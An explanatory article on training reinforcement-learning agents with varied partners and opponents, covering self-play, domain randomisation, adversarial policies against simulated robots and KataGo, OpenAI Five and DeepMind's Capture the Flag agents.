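# Training AI agents with varied partners: what games and invented languages show about generalisation

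## Why an agent trained with one partner fails with another, and what varying the partner is meant to do

Training with varied partners is a method in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by acting in a shared task. A program trained with a single partner often does badly with a different one, even when the new partner is just as skilled. The method trains the program with many partners instead, in the expectation that it will also cope with partners it has not encountered. Researchers have tried it in board games and video games, simulated wrestling and cooking, driving, negotiation and the invention of simple languages.

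In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts in an *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. Board-game players call the state a position and the action a move (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026). The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *return*, the total reward over one episode of the task.

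A *partner* is any other agent in the task, whether teammate, opponent, speaker or listener. In *self-play*, an agent plays only with or against copies of itself. In *population play*, several agents learn at the same time by playing one another. The *best response* to a partner or mixture of partners is the policy that scores highest with or against them. An agent in self-play is therefore always moving towards a best response to itself.

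A high score in self-play is weak evidence that an agent will do well with other partners. Researchers test this with *cross-play*, in which they pair agents trained in separate runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that agents that learn together can overfit to each other's policies, and proposed a way to measure the effect. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write that independently trained self-play policies are often incompatible with each other. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. The usual test pairs the agent with a *held-out partner*, one that the experimenter keeps out of training.

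### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor, ten times in a row. In each round, both pick a side. They pass if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Keeping left and keeping right are *conventions*, equally good ways to coordinate that each work only if both partners follow them.

Self-play solves this task immediately. One training run settles on left and scores ten out of ten with its own copy. Another run, from a different random start, settles on right and also scores ten out of ten. When the two agents are paired, they collide in every round. If runs settle on either side equally often, the average cross-play score is five out of ten.

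The agent now meets a stranger who either always keeps left or always keeps right, with equal probability. The table gives the expected number of successful rounds for three policies. The copying agent tosses a coin to choose its side in the first round, then always takes the side the stranger took in that round.

| Policy | Stranger keeps left | Stranger keeps right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
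| Always keep left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a coin every round | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the stranger's first choice | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The coin-tosser *tolerates* its partners. It does equally well with both, but its results are mediocre. The copying agent *identifies* its partner and adapts, so it loses only in the first round, before it has any information about that partner.

When an agent has no time to identify its partner, tolerating different partners can be the best it can do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers, once, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learned to choose the same one of the nine and scored 1.0 in training, but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Two agents that each pick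 at random among the nine score 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers can single out without prior agreement, and they score 0.9 if both choose it.

The corridor also shows why training with a single partner is a poor way to teach adaptation. With a partner who always keeps left, "always left" scores ten, and so does a copying agent that starts on the left, so training has no basis for favouring either policy. If a share *p* of the partners keep right instead, "always left" averages 10 − 10*p* and the copying agent averages 10 − *p*. The copying agent's advantage is therefore 9*p*, which is four and a half rounds when the pool is evenly split and less than a tenth of a round when one partner in a hundred keeps right.

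### Opponents and cycles

An agent copes better with an unfamiliar opponent than with an unfamiliar partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that leads to 8 points if both play well. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents that had never met a human in training could still beat experts at Go and similar games.

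Self-play has a different weakness in competitive games, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard illustration. If the first agent always plays rock and each new agent plays the best response to the one before, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each new agent beats its predecessor in every round, so the training record looks like unbroken progress, even though the fourth agent is identical to the first.

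Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's implicit assumption that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in a *transitive* game, where every agent has a strength rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. In a *cyclic* game, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. They prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric two-player contests is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and few games are purely one or the other.

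They propose keeping a population of agents and training each new agent against a mixture of its members. They tested this on two highly cyclic games in which players divide limited resources among several contests. Training against a mixture greatly outperformed self-play, and a uniform mixture did about as well as one weighted by the population's Nash equilibrium. An easy source of such opponents is the agent's own *checkpoints*, copies saved at various moments in training. The *partner pool* is the set from which training partners come, whether they are frozen or still learning.

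### The analogy with randomised simulators

Roboticists face a similar problem with simulators. A policy trained in one simulator fits that simulator's peculiarities and may fail on the real robot. *Domain randomisation* randomly changes the simulator's settings during training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that, with enough variability, the real world may appear to the model "as just another variation". In 2018, Peng and colleagues extended the idea from appearance to dynamics by varying mass, friction, damping and delay. Their robot then pushed real objects without further training, as He and Xu (2026) recount in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*

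The two methods have nearly the same objective. Write *J* for the expected return, π for the policy in training, ξ for a draw of simulator settings from a distribution Ξ, and ρ for a partner drawn from a pool *P*. Domain randomisation looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\Xi}\,[\,J(\pi;\,\xi)\,]$$

and training with varied partners looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim P}\,[\,J(\pi,\,\rho)\,].$$

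Self-play, by contrast, maximises *J*(π, π), the agent's score when paired with a copy of itself. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents for a cooking game with a pool of frozen partners, drew the parallel explicitly.

For frozen partners the parallel is exact. Suppose the next state *s′* depends on the current state *s*, the agent's action *a* and the partner's action *b*. If the partner follows a fixed rule ρ, its choices average out of the equation:

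$$T_{\rho}(s' \mid s, a) \;=\; \sum_{b} \rho(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

When the partner is frozen, the learner faces an ordinary one-agent environment in which the partner is part of the dynamics, like friction or wind. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent this way, with a learned model of a human player built into the environment. A pool of frozen partners is therefore a set of environments, and the second objective is a case of the first.

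Results about randomised simulators therefore carry over to frozen pools, at least in theory. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best policy over random simulators generally needs memory. Intuitively, such a policy should identify its simulator within a few steps and act well from then on. When the simulators are finite in number and clearly distinguishable, its loss compared with a policy built for the true environment grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the episode's length. The copying agent in the corridor does even better, losing half a round on average however many rounds follow, while "always left" loses half of all rounds. The theorem has two conditions that matter for partners. The true environment must be among the simulators, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in a bounded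 expected time. A partner who walks away for good after one collision would violate the second condition.

### The cost of too much variety

In robotics, varying the training conditions helps only up to a point. Zhao and Hospedales (2020), in *Robust Domain Randomised Reinforcement Learning through Peer-to-Peer Distillation*, measured this on simulated walking and running robots, using a single setting from 0 to 1 to control how widely conditions varied. At 1, the robot's mass varied by 50% in either direction, friction by 30% and gravity by 25%, and wind and starting position also varied. As the setting increased, return in training fell continually. Return in a held-out test environment first rose and then fell, dropping rapidly after about 0.5.

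Zhao and Hospedales attribute the drop to learning rather than to the policy's limits. They argue that experience from very different simulators gives noisy estimates of how to improve, so the agent eventually fails at the task altogether. Their method trained two learners, each on one simulator at a time, and penalised them for choosing different actions in the same state. Its test return stayed stable over a much wider range of settings, which supports their diagnosis.

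Even when learning succeeds, a second drawback is that a policy that has to work at every friction value tends to be cautious at all of them. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three widths of randomisation for a full-sized walking robot. The typical error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.345 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.201 with medium ranges and 0.265 with wide ones. Results for sideways and turning motion hardly changed, so the best width depends on what the robot has to do. According to He and Xu, engineers still find the best width largely by trial and error.

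*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of robot learning, notes that a training range containing the true value helps little if training almost never visits that value. The same problem arises in the corridor when only one of a hundred partners keeps right, because the agent rarely meets that partner.

### Where the analogy breaks

An engineer can usually put bounds on a physical setting such as friction, but has no comparable set of numbers to describe a person. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies robots meant to help people who have limited use of their arms. The researchers argue that human preferences, strategies and abilities are harder to capture in a training population than physical settings are, so the person the robot meets will probably lie outside that population. In one experiment, a simulated robot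 arm had to scratch an itch whose position only the simulated person knew. The robot trained on itches in three of four areas of the arms and was tested on the fourth. Methods that encode known environment parameters, which work well for robots acting alone, did not work well here. A robot that learned to predict the person's next movement from their interaction so far did better. The test people were also simulations, varied in a few chosen ways, and the researchers did not expect any such set to capture human diversity perfectly.

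More recent work tries to supply the missing parameters. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes partners generated from limits on human perception and movement reported in the physiological literature. These partners behave in broadly similar ways to real players but do not reproduce the full variation between them. No study has yet tested whether agents trained with these partners play better with people.

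Partners also adapt to the agent, whereas friction does not. When two copying agents meet in the corridor, each takes the side that the other took in the previous round. If their first choices match, they pass each other in all ten rounds. If the choices differ, they swap sides every round and collide all ten times. They average 5 passes, no better than a coin toss, although copying was close to perfect with every partner in the pool. An agent trained only with frozen partners has never met one that responds to it by learning. If the partners keep learning during training, the agent's environment keeps changing, and most theory for single agents no longer applies.

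The last difference is that conventions such as left and right allow no compromise, whereas nearby friction values usually call for similar movements, so one compromise gait can serve a whole range. Hu and colleagues address this with *other-play*, which they call a specific kind of domain randomisation. Each agent trains with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the same game, so that no arbitrary choice of label can become a shared habit. The designer must know in advance which labels are interchangeable, and Treutlein and colleagues showed that separate runs can still arrive at incompatible policies that are equally good by other-play's own standard.

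A designer who lacks that knowledge has to find partners with different conventions, and a large pool does not guarantee them. A hundred agents that all keep left teach the learner no more than one would. Strouse and colleagues point out that population play can even discourage variety when all the agents share the same reward, because they then do best by playing alike. The pool therefore needs *behavioural diversity*, which is how differently its members act in the same situations, by some stated measure.

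### New partners, new tasks and trained opponents

An agent that copes with unfamiliar partners may still fail in an unfamiliar task. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested the two separately in a small grid world with two goals, where a pair of agents earns a reward only if both meet at the same goal. Agents trained with fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Self-play agents trained with many goal locations handled new locations well but scored lower with new partners.

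A third test uses an opponent trained to beat the agent. *Exploitability* is the amount such an opponent can gain, and an agent's average score against a pool may not reveal it. Against a pool of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, an agent that always plays rock breaks even, as does an agent that mixes all three at random. An opponent that trains against the first agent will win every round, while no opponent can gain anything on average against the second. This is why some training schemes, such as the StarCraft II league, include agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

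An agent's skill at adapting to its partners can make it exploitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each training partner was fully defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents trained against randomly drawn partners learned to recognise a new partner within an episode and shift to the best response. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a fresh opponent against it alone. The opponent learned to exploit the way the frozen agent adapted, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward.

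## Wrestling robots, Dota 2 and Go: opponents drawn from the agent's own past

The easiest opponents to obtain for an agent are its own checkpoints, the copies saved earlier in training. They guard against forgetting, because an agent that still has to beat its older versions must keep the skills it used to beat them. The agent is also less likely to cycle through the same strategies, as can happen in plain self-play. It is less clear that old versions prepare an agent for opponents from outside its own history. The main evidence comes from simulated robots, the video game Dota 2 and the board game Go. For the robots and for Go, researchers later trained new opponents specifically to beat the finished agents.

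### Simulated wrestling

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated robots to compete in four games. Each robot was either a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints or a humanoid with 17. In Sumo, each robot tries to knock the other down or push it out of a ring. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick against the other. In the fourth game, the robots start face to face and race to opposite sides. The winner generally gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. Because an untrained robot almost never wins by accident, the researchers also rewarded basic skills such as standing and walking, and phased these rewards out early in training.

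When each robot trained only against the newest version of its opponent, one of the two became much better early on and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable. To find out how far back the choice should reach, the researchers numbered the saved versions from the start of training up to the latest, *v*, and drew each opponent at random from a range:

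$$\text{opponent} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\delta v,\; v).$$

If δ is 1, the opponent is always the latest version. If δ is 0.5, it comes from the more recent half of the history, and if δ is 0, it can be any version back to the untrained one. The researchers trained Sumo agents with four values of δ and made them play each other at many points during training. The table gives the average share of games each agent won and lost, and the rest were draws.

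| Opponents during training | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

In this cross-play test, training against older opponents helped both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of past versions was different for each. The humanoid did best when it trained against the recent half of its history. When it trained against the whole history, it lost about as often as when it trained against the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random is still a useful opponent in a small ring, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps. Using older opponents therefore adds variety, but also games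 from which the agent learns nothing.

Past opponents from a single run also all share the same random start. After long training, the researchers saw agents that played well against their own opponent but badly against opponents from runs with a different random start. They therefore trained three agents as a group. In each game, an agent faced a current or older version of a random member of the group. The best of these three then played the best of three agents that had trained separately. The group-trained agent did significantly better among humanoids, but the two were about equal among ants. The researchers suspect that separate ant runs turn out too similar for mixing them to make a difference.

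They also varied the positions of the ball and both players. The kicker learned a kick that worked only from one spot when the ball always started there, and it did not learn to kick at all when the positions varied widely from the beginning of training. Starting with small variations and gradually increasing them solved both problems. Zhao and Hospedales later saw a similar failure in robots that trained alone.

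### Opponents that the history did not contain

The Sumo comparison used opponents trained by the same method as the agents. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set a harder test for the agents that Bansal's team had released. Those agents had trained against random old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave's team froze one agent at a time and trained a new opponent, an *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary trained for only 20 million steps, less than 3% of the frozen agent's training.

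In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. The adversary beat it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's movements from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical starting position instead, the runner won 99% of games, so it had been losing because of what it saw. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

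The scoring rules may explain part of the gap in the runner's experience. In the original training, a blocker that stopped the runner but finished on the ground scored nothing, whereas Gleave's team counted any stopped run as a win for the blocker. The runner's past opponents therefore had little reason to learn to play from the ground. In Sumo, where a fallen robot loses, the adversary had to stay upright and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One humanoid fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did.

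When Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from almost nine games in ten to about one in ten. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of it. New adversaries trained against either of these runners won at least as often as the original adversary had, this time by lying in the way and tripping the runner.

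### New behaviour from competition alone

Competition can produce a wide range of skills without anyone designing a variety of partners. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents shared a single policy, and their only incentive to use the objects was to win. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. At about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

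Each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Fewer of these stages appeared when the researchers randomised the rooms and objects less. The agents later learned some new tasks faster than untrained agents did, though the differences were not large. These tests did not involve unfamiliar opponents.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five that lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls a character, called a hero, and each team tries to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the game over ten months of self-play. It played its current version in 80% of training games and a past version in the other 20%. The games against past versions were meant to keep it from forgetting how to handle strategies that the current version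 no longer used.

The system favoured past versions that could still win. It gave each past version *i* a quality score *q*ᵢ and picked opponents with a probability *p*ᵢ proportional to e to the power *q*ᵢ. A version whose score was one point lower was therefore about 2.7 times less likely to play. Every ten training iterations, the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. A past version that won its game kept its score. If it lost, the system lowered the score:

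$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where *N* is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by *p*ᵢ stops frequently chosen opponents from losing points merely because they play more. Suppose the current agent beats version *i* in a share *w*ᵢ of their games. For each game against a past version, the expected drop in *q*ᵢ is then *p*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ × η/(*N* *p*ᵢ), or η*w*ᵢ/*N*. Versions that always lose drift out of use, and those that still win often remain.

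The training games varied in other ways too. The system drew heroes at random from a set of 17, out of 117 in the full game, and altered their starting gold, speed, armour and other attributes. It also changed the items they bought, which otherwise followed a fixed script. A powerful monster that belongs to neither team started with anything from zero to full health, so weak early agents had a chance to kill it and learn it was worth attacking. Berner and colleagues compare this variation to the randomised simulators used in robotics.

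The Dota 2 experiments provide little evidence of how much each kind of variety helped. Randomly assigning heroes to parts of the map, to keep them from crowding together, had little benefit. Training with 80 heroes instead of 17 slowed early learning by about 20%. The test games for that comparison used only a small set of heroes, so they measured how much the extra variety slowed learning but not whether it might help against unfamiliar teams.

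In August 2018, OpenAI Five beat a team of commentators by two games to one, lost to the professional Team Secret by the same margin, and then lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. It preferred large early fights to gathering resources. Opponents could repeatedly exploit this by avoiding those fights and getting ahead, after which OpenAI Five could not recover. The August results fit this pattern, since its three wins each took less than 25 minutes and its five losses each took more than 35.

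From October 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams, including two against the world champions, OG. By then, it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. Training against past versions of itself may have contributed to this, but the game, the network and the training settings all changed during the same months. Berner and colleagues write that they settled many details of the system without testing each one separately.

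OpenAI then opened the system to the public for four days to see whether creative opponents could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so 13 of its losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of these teams may have found a reliable method, or they may simply have been very good. The trial was also a limited search for weaknesses because it lasted only four days.

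### An amateur-level player that beats the best Go program

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing itself and now plays far better than the best humans. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search looks ahead from the current position. Each step of the search is called a *visit*, so more visits per move mean a more thorough search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries learned only from their own moves, and when planning ahead they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They first played an early KataGo checkpoint with no search, then later checkpoints, and then opponents that searched more deeply.

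The first successful adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too soon, ending the game while the computer-Go scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against this version of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

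This second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detects the danger only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it already plays well beyond human strength. It still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware.

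The adversary is otherwise a weak player. Human amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had expected such cycles to become rarer among highly skilled Go players.

Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, but Wang's team knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness. Once it was known, a Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. A trained adversary might therefore also have been able to beat OpenAI Five, despite its good public record.

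### Adding the attack to training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This gave KataGo practice with the attack without bringing a new opponent into its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones.

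One defence trained KataGo and the adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained this new program from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top human players.

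The table compares the original ring adversary with adversaries that had further training against each defended program. The numbers in brackets are KataGo's or the new program's visits per move. These differ between rows, so the percentages do not rank the defences exactly.

| Program | Original adversary's win rate | Win rate after further adversary training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without the defence | 97.3% (4,096) | – | Wang and colleagues |
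| Attack positions added, May 2023 version | 0 of 50 games (32) | 47% (4,096); 17.5% (100,000) | Wang and colleagues |
| More positions added, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% (4,096) | Tseng and colleagues |
| Still more positions added, May 2024 version | 0% | 56% (65,536) | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% (65,536) | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | Tseng and colleagues |

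The defences made attacks more difficult, and each greatly reduced the original adversary's success, but all of them failed against an adversary that could adapt. More search also helped. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, changing its size, its position or the group of stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not carry its defence over from one to the next. One adversary instead led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating the board then prevented KataGo from recapturing. That adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with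 6% as much computing power as KataGo.

The nine-round contest came closest to training with a varied pool of opponents. Its final version of KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The researchers then trained a new adversary outside the contest, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The contest had therefore given protection against this new adversary when KataGo searched deeply.

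Each of the nine adversaries in the contest began as a copy of the previous one, so they formed another single lineage, much like an agent's own checkpoints. All of them used some form of the ring attack. Computing power also limited their variety, since training the attackers took 18 times as much of it as training the defender. Tseng's team suggest that finding attacks with less computing power would let a program train against many more of them.

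The transformer result shows that the convolutional design was not the only cause of the weakness, although the design may still affect how severe it is. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that its network, which alternates convolutional and transformer parts, significantly reduced a ring adversary's success rate from 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid was more robust but still vulnerable.

### Why past versions make a narrow sample

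The network design can't be the only cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. An agent may have little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way. In KataGo's case, one network evaluates the board for both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the side that owns the ring won't defend it and the other side won't try to capture it, so the error goes uncorrected.

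Older checkpoints would help only if they evaluated such positions differently. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against the latest KataGo also worked well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An adversary trained against that much earlier checkpoint did not work well against the later ones. KataGo's weaknesses had changed over time, but versions separated by about three-quarters of its training shared the weakness that the first adversary exploited. A pool of those versions would probably have contained no opponent that could exploit it.

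Training against opponents from other projects might not have removed the weakness either. Without any further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs that other teams had trained by similar methods. These rates are low, but amateurs beat the adversary, so it would be expected to lose almost every game. Human players have since used the ring attack to beat both programs.

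Nobody in these studies trained a Go program against a varied population, so they don't show that doing so would have protected KataGo. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used two much smaller games to compare an agent trained by self-play with one trained against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points. They measured how long a new adversary had to train before it could beat each agent.

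In a laser-tag game on a grid, the self-play agents had trained for 25 million steps, but an adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to outscore them. It needed almost twice as long against agents trained with 80 opponents, though training such an agent and its opponents took 81 times as much computation as self-play. The defence only delayed defeat, because adversaries that kept training eventually beat these agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' results got worse after a time. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an adversary against self-play agents may be less stable, and some of those agents were hard to beat from the start.

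In the other game, an agent had to work out which of two landmarks its opponent was protecting. Training with two opponents made the agent significantly harder to exploit than self-play did, and using 4, 8 or 16 opponents brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to the game's small number of broad strategies. They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many such strategies a game has than on how many positions it allows. They also ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were trained to differ from one another.

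## Capture the Flag: thirty agents trained together

The AI company DeepMind trained 30 agents together in a team game, so each agent played with and against a wider range of agents than its own checkpoints would provide. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. The work appeared in the journal *Science* in 2019. The agents beat experienced human players and also teamed up with them, on maps that were new to both. However, the training also tuned each agent's rewards and learning settings and varied the maps, so it is hard to tell how much the variety of partners contributed.

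### How a training game worked

The researchers used a version of Capture the Flag from the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Two teams start at opposite bases, each with a flag. A player scores by touching the other team's flag and carrying it home while their own flag is at their base. Players can "tag" opponents from a distance, and a tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own position, chose an action 15 times a second, and had no separate channel for talking to its teammate.

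For each two-against-two training game, the system first chose an indoor or outdoor map. Indoor maps were mazes of rooms and corridors, and the system generated a new one for every game. Outdoor maps were hilly landscapes from a stock of 1,000, of which the researchers reserved 10 for testing.

The system then picked one agent, *p*, at random from the 30 and added three others, favouring those of similar skill. If *p* had an estimated probability *P* of beating another agent, that agent's chance of joining the game was proportional to

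$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(P-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\tfrac{1}{6}.$$

An evenly matched agent has a weight of 1. An agent that *p* would beat in five games out of six, or that would beat *p* that often, has a weight of 0.14, so the system was about a seventh as likely to choose it. The weighting was meant to avoid one-sided games, from which agents learn little. The system then split the four players into teams at random, so any two agents in a game were teammates a third of the time and opponents the rest. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games.

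### Learned rewards and copies of strong agents

A single win or loss after five minutes gives little information about which of an agent's 4,500 actions mattered. The researchers therefore rewarded or penalised the agents for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, getting tagged or having a teammate score. Each agent had its own weight for each event. The weights started at random sizes, positive for good events and negative for bad ones, and changed during training.

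Learning took place on two levels. On the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's policy π*ₚ* to collect as much of its own reward as possible:

$$\max_{\pi_p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho,\,\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_p(e_t)\Big].$$

Here *e*ₜ is the event at step *t*, *w*ₚ gives the agent's weight for it, ρ stands for the other three players and ξ for the map. The factor γ is 0.99, so a reward seven seconds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. On the outer level, the system adjusted the weights *w*ₚ and the learning settings φ*ₚ* (*hyperparameters* such as the learning rate) to win more games:

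$$\max_{w_p,\,\phi_p}\;\Pr_{\rho,\,\xi}\big(p\text{'s team wins}\big).$$

Both objectives average over partners and maps, so the experiment combined varied partners with a form of domain randomisation.

The outer level used *population-based training*, a method that copies and alters agents while they are still learning. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another chosen at random from the population, estimating how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. If the estimate crossed a set threshold, the weaker agent took over the stronger one's policy, reward weights and learning settings. Nearly every inherited value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the system made no more such changes to that agent for 1,000 games.

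This process changed what the agents pursued. Early in training, they got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

### Playing with and against people

In the main test, forty people with experience of first-person games each played seven games on new indoor maps, in teams drawn at random from humans and agents. The players could not talk to each other and did not know which of the others were human. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, according to *Capture the Flag*, an update on the project by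 Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019).

The researchers summarised the results as *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess, which converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. They defined a team's rating *R* as the sum of its players' ratings:

$$\Pr(\text{blue beats red})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_{\text{blue}}-R_{\text{red}})/400}}.$$

Synced (2019) reports ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. By this formula, two agents would beat two strong humans about 97% of the time.

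The agents had never trained with a person, so this was a test of zero-shot coordination. But the results are stronger evidence of skill than of teamwork, because a fast, accurate player helps almost any team, even one whose members barely cooperate. The ratings can't separate the two, because adding up teammates' ratings doesn't account for pairs that play together unusually well or badly. A more direct test would compare how an agent performs with a human teammate and with an equally skilled agent.

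The agents also coped with some changes to the game itself. They had trained only in pairs on two sizes of indoor map, but the researchers also tested them with one to four players a side and on larger maps. PCGamesN reported that teams of agents won 74% of their tournament games, compared with about 65% for larger teams of agents and 52% for the strongest human teams.

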